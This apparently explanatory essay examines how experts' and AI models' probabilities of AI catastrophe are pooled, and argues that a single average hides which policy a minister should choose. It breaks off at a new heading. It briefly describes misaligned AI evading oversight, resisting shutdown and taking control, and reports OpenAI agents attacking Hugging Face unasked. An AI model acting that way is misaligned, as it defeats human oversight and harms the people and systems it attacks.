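# Averaging experts' AI catastrophe probabilities and what the average hides about policy

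## What an averaged AI catastrophe estimate is

For some years, research groups have asked experts how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a global catastrophe, and have combined the answers into a single probability. More recently, they have also asked AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, published one such estimate in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). It gives a 6% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will have caused a disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. This figure is the median of four AI models' answers on 10 September 2026.

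A 6% probability of some 800 million deaths is high and would justify a good deal of effort, but the figure doesn't show a government minister which policy would work best. The effort could go into slowing the AI companies down, keeping weapons knowledge out of their products, or building AI faster so that a hostile state does not develop it first.

### The headline estimate

An averaged AI catastrophe estimate is calculated from headline estimates, each of which is one expert's single overall probability of an AI catastrophe. People in the industry call this probability P(doom), which *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes as shorthand for a best guess. The estimates range from effectively zero, given by AMI Labs founder Yann LeCun, to 99%, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

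Some of that spread comes from the word "doom", which people use for at least three events. Extinction is the death of every human being. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* requires only that a catastrophe kill over 10% of humanity within five years. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but loses control of its future for good, and researchers often put it in the same question as extinction. Either of the last two can happen without the other. If AI systems ran the world forever but killed nobody, that would be disempowerment but wouldn't meet the 10% definition. An engineered plague that killed a billion people but left governments standing would meet the 10% definition but wouldn't be disempowerment. People also use different deadlines, with some meaning the next ten years, some meaning this century, and some giving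 no date.

Each of these events could have several causes, and a headline estimate combines them all. Scribner reports that experts generally worry about two broad causes, people losing control of AI and people using it as a weapon. In the first, a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) evades oversight, resists shutdown and takes control. In the second, someone uses AI to build a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack infrastructure on a scale previously out of reach. Two other causes come up often. A small group could use AI to seize power and keep it, or AI could fail in a system that many lives depend on, such as a power grid or a military command.

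### Three ways to pool

Pooling turns several people's probabilities into one. Suppose that five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

The mean is the sum of the five answers divided by five, or 13.6%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. Statisticians call a mean of probabilities a linear pool. The weights need not be equal, so an organiser who trusts one expert more can count that expert's answer twice.

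The third rule takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds, where odds are the chance that the event happens against the chance that it does not. The five answers become odds of 1 to 99, 1 to 49, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Multiplying the right-hand numbers gives 829,521, and because there are five experts, we take the fifth root, which is about 15.3. The pooled odds are therefore 1 to 15.3, a probability of 6.1%.

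One set of answers has therefore produced 5%, 6.1% and 13.6%. The rules also react differently when a single expert moves:

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | Lowest answer falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.6% | 21.6% | 13.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 9.2% | 2.5% |

The median ignores both changes, which protects it against joke answers and typing errors but also discards whatever the most worried expert knows. The mean depends heavily on the high answers and barely changes when a low answer moves from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. The geometric mean of odds changes a lot in that case. There is some justification for this, since by the rules of probability new evidence multiplies a person's odds. But a single answer of 0 makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever everyone else answered, which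 is a real problem on a subject where LeCun's answer is effectively zero.

### Why pooling usually improves accuracy

Part of the case for averaging is plain algebra. Score each of the five experts by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happens, counting a catastrophe as 1 and its absence as 0. Forecasters call this the Brier score, and lower is better. If no catastrophe comes, the five experts score 0.0526 on average, while their mean of 13.6% scores 0.0185. If one does come, the experts average 0.7806 and the mean scores 0.7465. The mean wins by 0.0341 both times, and 0.0341 is the variance of the five answers. The relation holds for any set of probabilities and either outcome:

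*squared error of the mean = average squared error of the experts − variance of their answers*

So the mean never scores worse than its contributors do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. It can easily score worse than the best contributor, but nobody knows in advance who that is. Most AI catastrophe figures in circulation are medians, which can score worse than the contributors' average. In the example, the median would score 0.9025 if the catastrophe happened, much worse than the experts' average score.

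Beyond that, how much pooling improves accuracy depends on whether the experts' errors are independent. An expert's error here is the gap between their answer and the probability that a perfect reasoner would give on all the available evidence. If experts typically miss by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, high and low misses partly cancel, and the typical error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of experts, to 2 points for 25 experts and 1 point for 100. But experts who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues will share some of their errors. If any two experts' errors correlate at 0.3, the mean of 25 answers still misses by about 5.7 points, and adding more experts can't bring that below about 5.5.

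Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other fields, but that how far this carries over to AI forecasts is an open question. Their own data contain a sizeable shared error. They asked half of the respondents how likely it was that, by certain years, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked the other half by what year the chance of this would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. With 1,714 respondents, individual noise cannot explain this twofold difference, and a larger sample would not have removed it.

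### The figures

The Forecasting Research Institute runs two of the main current sources, one of which is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer forecasting questions every month. The panel answered questions about catastrophic risk between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

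The other is the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models, which the institute launched on 11 September 2026. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

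| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe, expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe, four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, expert panel | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, four AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The two sources use slightly different wordings, but both are about the death of roughly a tenth of humanity. The models' figure for 2050 is three times the experts'. That gap is not a good reason to dismiss the models, because in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, on the institute's benchmark of forecasting skill. But a benchmark can score only questions whose answers are already known, and the four models probably share many of their mistakes because they learned from much of the same text.

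The median also comes from only four forecasts. For 2050, the lowest was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models' forecasts must have averaged 6%, and the mean of all four was about 5.3%. The three forecasts other than Opus 5's were between 4.5% and 7.5%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the same dashboard's 2050 figure as less than 5%, perhaps from a later weekly run. The institute also publishes forecasts from both sources that assume faster or slower AI progress, or a particular policy.

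Before these, the number that people quoted most came from the survey by Grace and colleagues. In the autumn of 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they had contacted. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, and a journalist could truthfully report either. The mean was so much higher because, as in the example of the five experts, most people gave low answers and a minority gave very high ones.

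The wording of the question also affected the estimates. A separate group of 661 respondents answered a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This event cannot be more probable than the broader one, which includes it, yet the group's median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, and its mean was 19.4%. A third group, whose question added a limit of 100 years, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The researchers' 2023 median of 5% matches the expert panel's 5% by 2100 only by coincidence, because the researchers were estimating extinction or disempowerment at any date and the panel was estimating mass death within this century.

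A pooled estimate also depends on who answers, so a reader who does not know the group cannot do much with the number. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put nearly the same question to an audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket in about an hour. The question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have pushed answers up, and people who attend a talk on a book with that title are not a representative sample of the public.

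### September 2026

Such probabilities entered American politics in the second week of September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. News outlets around the world reported his estimate, including BNN Bloomberg in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, called 10% within a decade "not unreasonable". A month earlier he had told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

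Members of Congress drew very different conclusions from the warning, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists several. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu was pushing a bill to make developers build in a "kill switch" that a human can activate. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, and Representative Nathaniel Moran asked for prudent policymaking because "we need AI to flourish". President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction but worried that the United States might lose the AI race to China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The European Commission called for global rules in the same week.

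Trump disputes the number itself, so it is not surprising that he wants a different policy. The differences among the others are harder to explain. A pause, a shut-off mechanism and a committee are different remedies, and accepting Hubinger's 10% would not by itself give someone a reason to choose one over another.

Critics of P(doom) mostly attack its reliability. Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that combining baseless numbers only yields a single baseless number. Harford raises a separate problem that would remain even if the numbers were good. He retells a story about strategic planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the planners had not seriously considered whether the computing would happen in mainframes or in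 laptops and game consoles, and the company's strategy depended on that.

A pooled estimate of AI catastrophe may hide disagreement about what would cause it. Two experts can both say 10% when one fears a system that escapes human control and the other fears a terrorist with an engineered virus, and a policy that lowers the first risk might raise the second. Even an accurate pooled estimate may therefore not determine which policy a minister should choose. How much this matters depends on how experts actually differ, how often policies reduce one risk but increase another, and whether other ways of questioning experts give better advice. The average may be enough for a minister who only has to decide whether AI risk deserves a budget at all.

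## How one average can fit opposite recommendations

Suppose a minister asks two experts, A and B, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and both answer 20%. The experts and their numbers are invented, but small round figures make it easy to see where information is lost.

### Two experts who both answer 20%

Of A's 20%, 18 percentage points come from misaligned AI that escapes human control and 2 from people who use AI as a weapon. For B, these two figures are reversed. The points add up because each catastrophe in the example has exactly one cause. Both experts assume the baseline policy, in which the government carries on as it does now.

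The minister is considering two alternatives. Under a pause, the country's AI companies would stop training more powerful systems for some years. Under a race, the government would help them to build such systems as fast as possible. The probability of catastrophe if a stated policy is put in place is a policy-conditional estimate, and A and B would give these:

| Policy | A: misaligned AI + hostile use | A's total | B: misaligned AI + hostile use | B's total |
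|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 + 2 | 20% | 2 + 18 | 20% |
| Pause | 6 + 3 | 9% | 1 + 28 | 29% |
| Race | 28 + 1 | 29% | 3 + 6 | 9% |

A expects a pause to cut the risk from misaligned systems by two-thirds, because it would give researchers time to learn how to control AI. A also accepts that a hostile state could catch up in the meantime, and so raises the risk of hostile use by half. That risk was only 2 points, so the pause adds 1 point, much less than it removes.

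B nearly agrees with A about what a pause would do to each risk. B thinks it would halve the risk from misaligned AI and add slightly more than half to the risk of hostile use. Because hostile use makes up nearly all of B's 20%, the pause removes 1 point of misalignment risk and adds 10 points of hostile-use risk. The policy effect, meaning the difference a policy makes compared with the baseline, is a fall of 11 points for A and a rise of 9 for B. The experts disagree about which risk is larger, but nobody could tell that from their two answers of 20%.

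Now imagine three panels with two members each. Panel AA has two people who think like A, panel BB has two who think like B, and panel AB has one of each. Their mean answers are:

| Panel | Baseline | Pause | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 20% | 9% | 29% |
| AB | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| BB | 20% | 29% | 9% |

All three panels would publish the same average probability of catastrophe, but a minister advised by AA should pause, while one advised by BB should race. Panel AB's averages make pausing and racing look equally good and barely better than doing nothing. Yet each of its members believes that one of these policies would more than halve the risk and the other would raise it by almost half.

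How often real policies conflict in this way is a factual question, but people do attach opposite policies to similar numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting work on AI far more capable than humans, cites estimates of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. It also cites a survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and it presents all these figures as evidence of a consensus about misaligned AI. But neither man names a cause in the words it quotes. Bengio spoke of a probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

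Amodei is still building AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all mentioned estimates of about 10–25% and have not slowed development. Self-interest may explain some of this, but continuing is also consistent with their estimates, since anyone who reasoned like B would do the same.

The paper also shows that very different views can produce a figure near 20%. It builds the probability of doom from four component probabilities. Someone who knows nothing and puts 50% on each of the four ends up near 20%. So does someone who is sure that transformative AI is coming and gives humanity some chance of controlling and aligning it. A third person could expect AI to escape control, but think it will most likely share human goals and accept correction, and still arrive at about 20%. Because this person is relying on alignment to hold after control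 fails, they would presumably want the money to go to alignment research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI extinction, dislikes P(doom) partly for this reason. In a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he objects that people with the same number "may have wildly different models", and that the useful probability is one conditional on an action. He would rather ask what minimum policy people think would prevent extinction. One commenter on the post asked whether he meant policy set by a treaty or by a single government. Another pointed out that any policy leaves some probability of extinction, so nobody can answer without first deciding how much is acceptable. A third thought it reasonable to ask for the probability of an AI takeover, but added that this probability depends on the variables that matter for decisions.

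### Why a better averaging rule does not help

The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds can give different results, but here they all give 20%, so the problem does not come from the choice of average. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) defines unanimity preservation as the requirement that when all the members of a group hold the same opinions, those become the group's opinions. Any rule that meets this requirement and uses only the two answers of 20% must return 20%.

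Some rules for combining experts' answers can give a result lower than every answer. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of Dempster's rule, which treats experts as independent witnesses. Lohn takes two experts who put 15% and 20% on a catastrophe and the rest on no catastrophe. The rule combines their answers into 4.2%, because two independent witnesses against a catastrophe are stronger evidence than one. For two answers of 20%, the same calculation gives 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.64), or 5.9%.

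But it gives 5.9% for AA, AB and BB. The three panels give the same answers, so any rule that uses only those answers must give the same result for each panel. Publishing a range would not help either. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe rules that turn answers of 20% and 40% into an interval from 20% to 40%. A and B both answer 20%, so their interval would contain only 20%.

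A pooling rule could do more if the experts gave a probability for each cause of catastrophe as well as the total, and Dietrich and List give a reason to want this. The linear pool has a property they call eventwise independence, meaning that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. They report a theorem that, when there are more than two possible states of the world, linear pools are the only rules that have this property and also preserve unanimity. But they doubt that the property makes sense for events made up of unrelated parts, such as "snow or wind". They see no reason why the group's probability for that event, which is of the same kind as "misaligned AI or hostile use", should ignore what its members think about snow and about wind separately.

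A geometric pool can take the parts into account by multiplying A's probability by B's for each of three outcomes (a catastrophe from misaligned AI, a catastrophe from hostile use, and no catastrophe) and taking the square root. The results are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.80, which sum to 0.92. Dividing each by 0.92 makes them sum to 1 and puts the total probability of a catastrophe at 13%, even though both experts said 20%. Whether 13% is a better estimate is debatable. The rule raises the probability of "no catastrophe" because that is the only outcome to which both experts give a high probability.

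Panel AB would therefore get a different figure from the other two, but panels AA and BB, which have opposite recommendations, would both still get 20%. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no pooling strategy suits every occasion, and they treat making a group's beliefs accurate and guiding its actions as separate goals. A minister choosing between a pause and a race needs to guide action, and so needs to ask the experts about each option.

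Lohn worries that a single probability also leaves out how much the expert knows. A probability of 25% could come from someone who has all the relevant evidence and finds that a quarter of it points to catastrophe, or from someone who has almost no evidence, which happens to divide in the same proportion. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. These questions would be useful, but they wouldn't distinguish A from B, who could give identical answers to both.

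### A policy that is nobody's first choice

Suppose the minister's staff suggest a fourth policy as a hedge. AI companies may continue, but they must pass outside safety tests before each release, and the government spends heavily on defences against AI-assisted attacks. A and B both put the probability of catastrophe under this policy at 14%.

A still prefers the pause and B still prefers the race, each at 9%. But panel AB's averages are now 14% for the hedge, 19% for the pause, 19% for the race and 20% for the baseline. These averages clearly favor the hedge, which is a sensible recommendation. To get it, the minister only had to average the answers to a different question, how likely a catastrophe is under each policy. There is more than one way to pool these policy-conditional estimates, but here the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all put the hedge first.

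The hedge can still be best when the minister trusts one expert more than the other. Let *w* be the minister's confidence that A is right. The risk under a pause is then 9% × *w* + 29% × (1 − *w*), which is below the hedge's 14% only when *w* is above 75%. Likewise, a race has a lower risk than the hedge only if the minister is more than 75% confident in B. Between those thresholds, the hedge is best. It also has the lowest worst-case risk, at 14% whoever is right, compared with 29% for a pause or a race.

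Some advice to the American government resembles the hedge. The research organisation RAND has recommended that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, according to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) favours a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience, with aligning AI systems as only one part.

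A good hedge may not exist, and the 14% is an assumption of the example. A partial pause might be too short for safety researchers to achieve much but long enough for a rival state to catch up, and both experts might then put the probability of catastrophe above 20%. The minister would have to ask them about the compromise itself, because their estimates for the pause and the race don't determine the figure for a policy halfway between them.

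### What it would be worth to know who is right

We can use the same numbers to calculate how much the minister would gain by settling the disagreement. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be right. Without further information, the minister picks the hedge and accepts a risk of 14%. If the minister could first learn which expert is right, they would pause if it was A and race if it was B, and the risk would be 9% either way. The difference of 5 percentage points is the value of information, which is how much better a decision would turn out on average if someone answered a question first. For a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, 5 points amount to 40 million expected deaths, enough to justify a great deal of research.

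A good compromise reduces the value of finding out who is right. Without the hedge, the information would be worth 10 points, because the minister would be left at 19%.

No real study would settle the matter with certainty. If a study identifies the right expert with probability *q*, following it leaves a risk of 9% × *q* + 29% × (1 − *q*). The minister can also ignore the study and stay with the hedge.

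| Chance that the study points to the right expert | Best response | Risk | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Ignore it and hedge | 14% | 0 points |
| 80% | Follow it | 13% | 1 point |
| 90% | Follow it | 11% | 3 points |
| 100% | Follow it | 9% | 5 points |

A study that is right 70% of the time provides evidence, but it is worthless for this decision because no result would change what the minister does. The calculation also leaves out the effect of waiting for the result. If the study takes three years and the baseline continues meanwhile, some of the risk falls within that period.

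Members of AA see no value in a study of who is right, since they all agree, and the same is true of BB. Only AB has something to gain from one. Because all three panels report 20%, the headline estimates don't show these differences.

Real disagreements are harder to settle than the example implies. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a study of 22 people. One group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. The institute looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together. The best one it found would be expected to close only about 1 point of the 25-point gap. Research can still be worthwhile, because a small change in probability can matter if the decision is close.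 In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that reducing uncertainty should be a top policy goal. The calculation for A and B supports this, as long as the research addresses something that would change the choice of policy.

### When the headline is enough

There are decisions for which the headline estimate is all that anyone needs, and a short formula identifies them. It gives the average reduction in risk that a panel expects from a policy:

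*mean reduction = mean(r) × mean(p) + cov(r, p)*

Here *p* is an expert's headline estimate, the probability of catastrophe under the baseline policy, and *r* is the proportion of that risk the expert thinks the policy would remove. An expert whose estimate falls from 20% to 9% under the policy has an *r* of 11 ÷ 20, or 0.55. If the expert thinks the policy would increase the risk, *r* is negative. The means are taken over all the experts. The last term, cov(*r*, *p*), is the covariance, which is the average across experts of *r* minus the mean *r*, multiplied by *p* minus the mean *p*. It is positive if experts with a higher *p* tend to have a higher *r*, and negative if they tend to have a lower one.

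For the pause, panel AB's two values of *r* are 0.55 and −0.45, so their mean is 0.05. Both experts have a *p* of 20%, so the mean of *p* is 20% and the covariance is zero. The formula gives 0.05 × 20%, or 1 point, which is the fall from 20% to 19% in the table of panels. The mean *r* is 0.55 for AA and −0.45 for BB. The panels differ only in *r*, which a survey of headline estimates alone doesn't include.

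If all the experts share one value of *r*, however, the covariance is zero whatever their headline estimates, and the mean reduction is *r* times the mean headline estimate. Suppose everyone agrees that some emergency measure, such as large stocks of food and medicine, would avert a quarter of AI catastrophes whatever their cause. A's estimate would fall from 18 + 2 to 13.5 + 1.5 and B's from 2 + 18 to 1.5 + 13.5, so both would fall from 20% to 15%. With *r* fixed at a quarter, the mean reduction depends only on the mean headline estimate, not on how each expert splits the risk between causes. It is 5 percentage points at a mean of 20% and a tenth of a point at a mean of 0.4%.

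The mean is the right average for estimating how much a policy would reduce risk. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If a policy removed a quarter of the risk each respondent estimated, the median would fall by 1.25 percentage points and the mean by about 4. Only the fall in the mean equals the average reduction that respondents would expect.

When *r* varies, the mean headline and the mean *r* together are still not enough. Take one expert whose headline estimate is 2% and another whose estimate is 38%, with a mean of 20%. In all three rows below, they think on average that the policy would remove half of the risk:

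| Share of the risk removed, according to the 2% expert | According to the 38% expert | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 10% | 2.8 points |
| 10% | 90% | 17.2 points |

The second row could describe a modest safety rule. An optimist thinks it would remove most of a small danger, and a pessimist thinks it would hardly slow down a superintelligence. The third row could describe a strict international halt, which the pessimist thinks would work and the optimist thinks is irrelevant. The covariance makes the benefit six times greater in the third row than in the second. A survey can measure the covariance only if it asks the same people both questions and keeps each person's answers together.

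The average headline estimate also sets an upper limit on what any policy could achieve, since no policy can remove more than all of the risk. If experts put the risk of an 800-million-death catastrophe at 0.01% on average, even a perfect policy would save at most 80,000 lives in expectation. The minister could compare that with the cost of a long pause and perhaps drop the idea. A high estimate can't be used in the same way to support a pause, because a risk can be large without any particular policy reducing it. Nor is a high estimate enough to justify spending, since a government may achieve more by spending on a 1% risk with an easy remedy than on a 20% risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

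### What averages are good for

Even so, governments have to decide how much attention a problem deserves before they know which remedies work, and at that stage an average is a sensible guide. The 2050 medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (2% for AI, 4.2% for all causes) suggest that its members see AI as roughly half of the total danger, though dividing one median by another gives only an approximate share. An official can use that estimate to decide how many analysts should work on AI and how many on pandemics or nuclear war, and the analysts can then look into *r*.

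In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger defends such figures as a "reference set of probabilities". Karger observes that people at congressional hearings and policy workshops assume the risks are big enough to matter but seldom say how likely they think those risks are. Published figures let them at least say whether their estimates are higher or lower than the experts' and explain why. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, gives an example of the confusion this avoids. Someone who says AI risk is high could mean 2%, which is high considering the consequences, or 40%.

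People can interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Still, the number helped her listeners see that they disagreed with her about what counts as optimism, which would have been harder if she had only said she was hopeful.

Averages are also good for tracking change. Karger compares them with the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. A pooled probability can respond to events faster and more clearly than commentary. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began on 24 February.

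But the comparison with inflation also weakens the case for the headline figure. When central bankers see a forecast of higher inflation, they ask whether the cause is strong demand or a shortage of supplies, because raising interest rates is a much better response to strong demand. If panel AB's figure rose from 20% to 25%, the minister would have good reason to call the experts back, and would have to ask them which risk had grown. Karger evidently has more than headline figures in mind, since the institute wants to track what people expect policies to do as well as how large they think the risks are.

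Officials often want explanations as well as numbers. Karger mentions research by Michael Horowitz and colleagues on why American intelligence agencies made little use of crowd forecasts that had proved accurate. Bureaucracy and poor incentives were partly to blame, but decision-makers also wanted the reasons behind a forecast and weren't prepared to "just take a number and run". Karger thinks this reluctance might be a good thing.

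### Bad numbers and the wrong question

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known criticism of these probabilities, which is separate from the one about A and B. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast must be able to justify the forecast to those people. They consider three ways to justify one and reject each for AI. A forecaster can extrapolate from similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing similar enough to human extinction caused by AI has happened. A forecaster can calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for technological progress and government. Otherwise the forecaster has to rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting probabilities as guesses.

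Forecasters' guesses vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers indistinguishable from zero on the published chart. These answers differed by at least a factor of 100, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

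They also think a track record can't show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The second forecaster exaggerates rare dangers enormously but is hardly ever penalized for it, because rare events make up so few of the questions. An examiner would need around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart confidently under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. So a good record of forecasting elections and wars is little evidence that someone's 1% for extinction shouldn't be 0.0001%.

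This last argument is strong, and it applies to averages as much as to individual forecasts if forecasters share a tendency to exaggerate. Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion is more open to question. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. A reader commented below the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Calling the risk negligible is also a forecast, and it is vaguer than a probability because readers will differ about how small "negligible" is.

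They complain that the numbers are bad. The minister's problem, like that of Harford's mainframe planners, is that the numbers don't measure what the decision depends on, and it would remain even if a perfect forecaster confirmed the 20%. Bad numbers can also be harmless. Suppose that experts' headline estimates run from 0.01% to 50% and nobody can say who is right, but every expert thinks that a certain safety test would reduce the risk with no drawbacks. The decision to run the test is then easy despite the disagreement over the estimates.

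A policy can suit every headline estimate and still be a bad bet. A and B both estimate 20%, yet a pause would be excellent in one case and disastrous in the other. To be safe, a policy has to work across the different views of what causes the danger, as the hedge does. In their list of further reading, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser, which explains that two forecasts with the same risk estimate can have very different implications for policymakers. They use it to ask how solid the evidence is and how widely reasonable people differ, but they don't apply it to causes.

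Another commenter on the essay argues that policymaking needs a causal estimate of what an intervention would do, and that it isn't clear how P(doom) provides one. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and humanity was certain to deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but the deflection would still be necessary. An expert's overall estimate for AI likewise includes a guess about what governments and companies will do, so a low figure may mean that the expert thinks the danger is small or expects a vigorous response.

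A minister can compare the probability of catastrophe under a pause with the probability under the government's present plans. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless for AI, because no one can define a baseline without any safety work. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. But the minister's comparison doesn't require a baseline without safety work.

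## Policies that lower one AI risk and raise another

In the invented example of experts A and B, a pause lowered the risk from misaligned AI but raised the risk of hostile use, and a race did the reverse. American companies and the US government argued over nearly the same choice in the second half of 2026. Real policies are more complicated than the example, partly because a single policy can affect at least four risks: misaligned AI, misuse by individuals, hostile states, and a small group seizing power.

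### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement with 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories thought that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown. Without these tools, they argued, competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

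Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

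Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that the industry should slow down.

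President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", and that guardrails were possible but "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. Most Americans seem to disagree with him. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026, one from January and four from the weeks after Trump's remarks, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

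David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, objected on different grounds. He accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", or rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. But he also wrote that if a company's unreleased models were frightening enough, he would support its decision to slow down, and that it should stop pretending to need permission. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, quotes both men at length. Trump disputes that the danger exists, while Sacks objects to who gains from the rules and who gets to decide, so his objection could stand even if he and Amodei gave the same probability of catastrophe.

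### Pausing or slowing down

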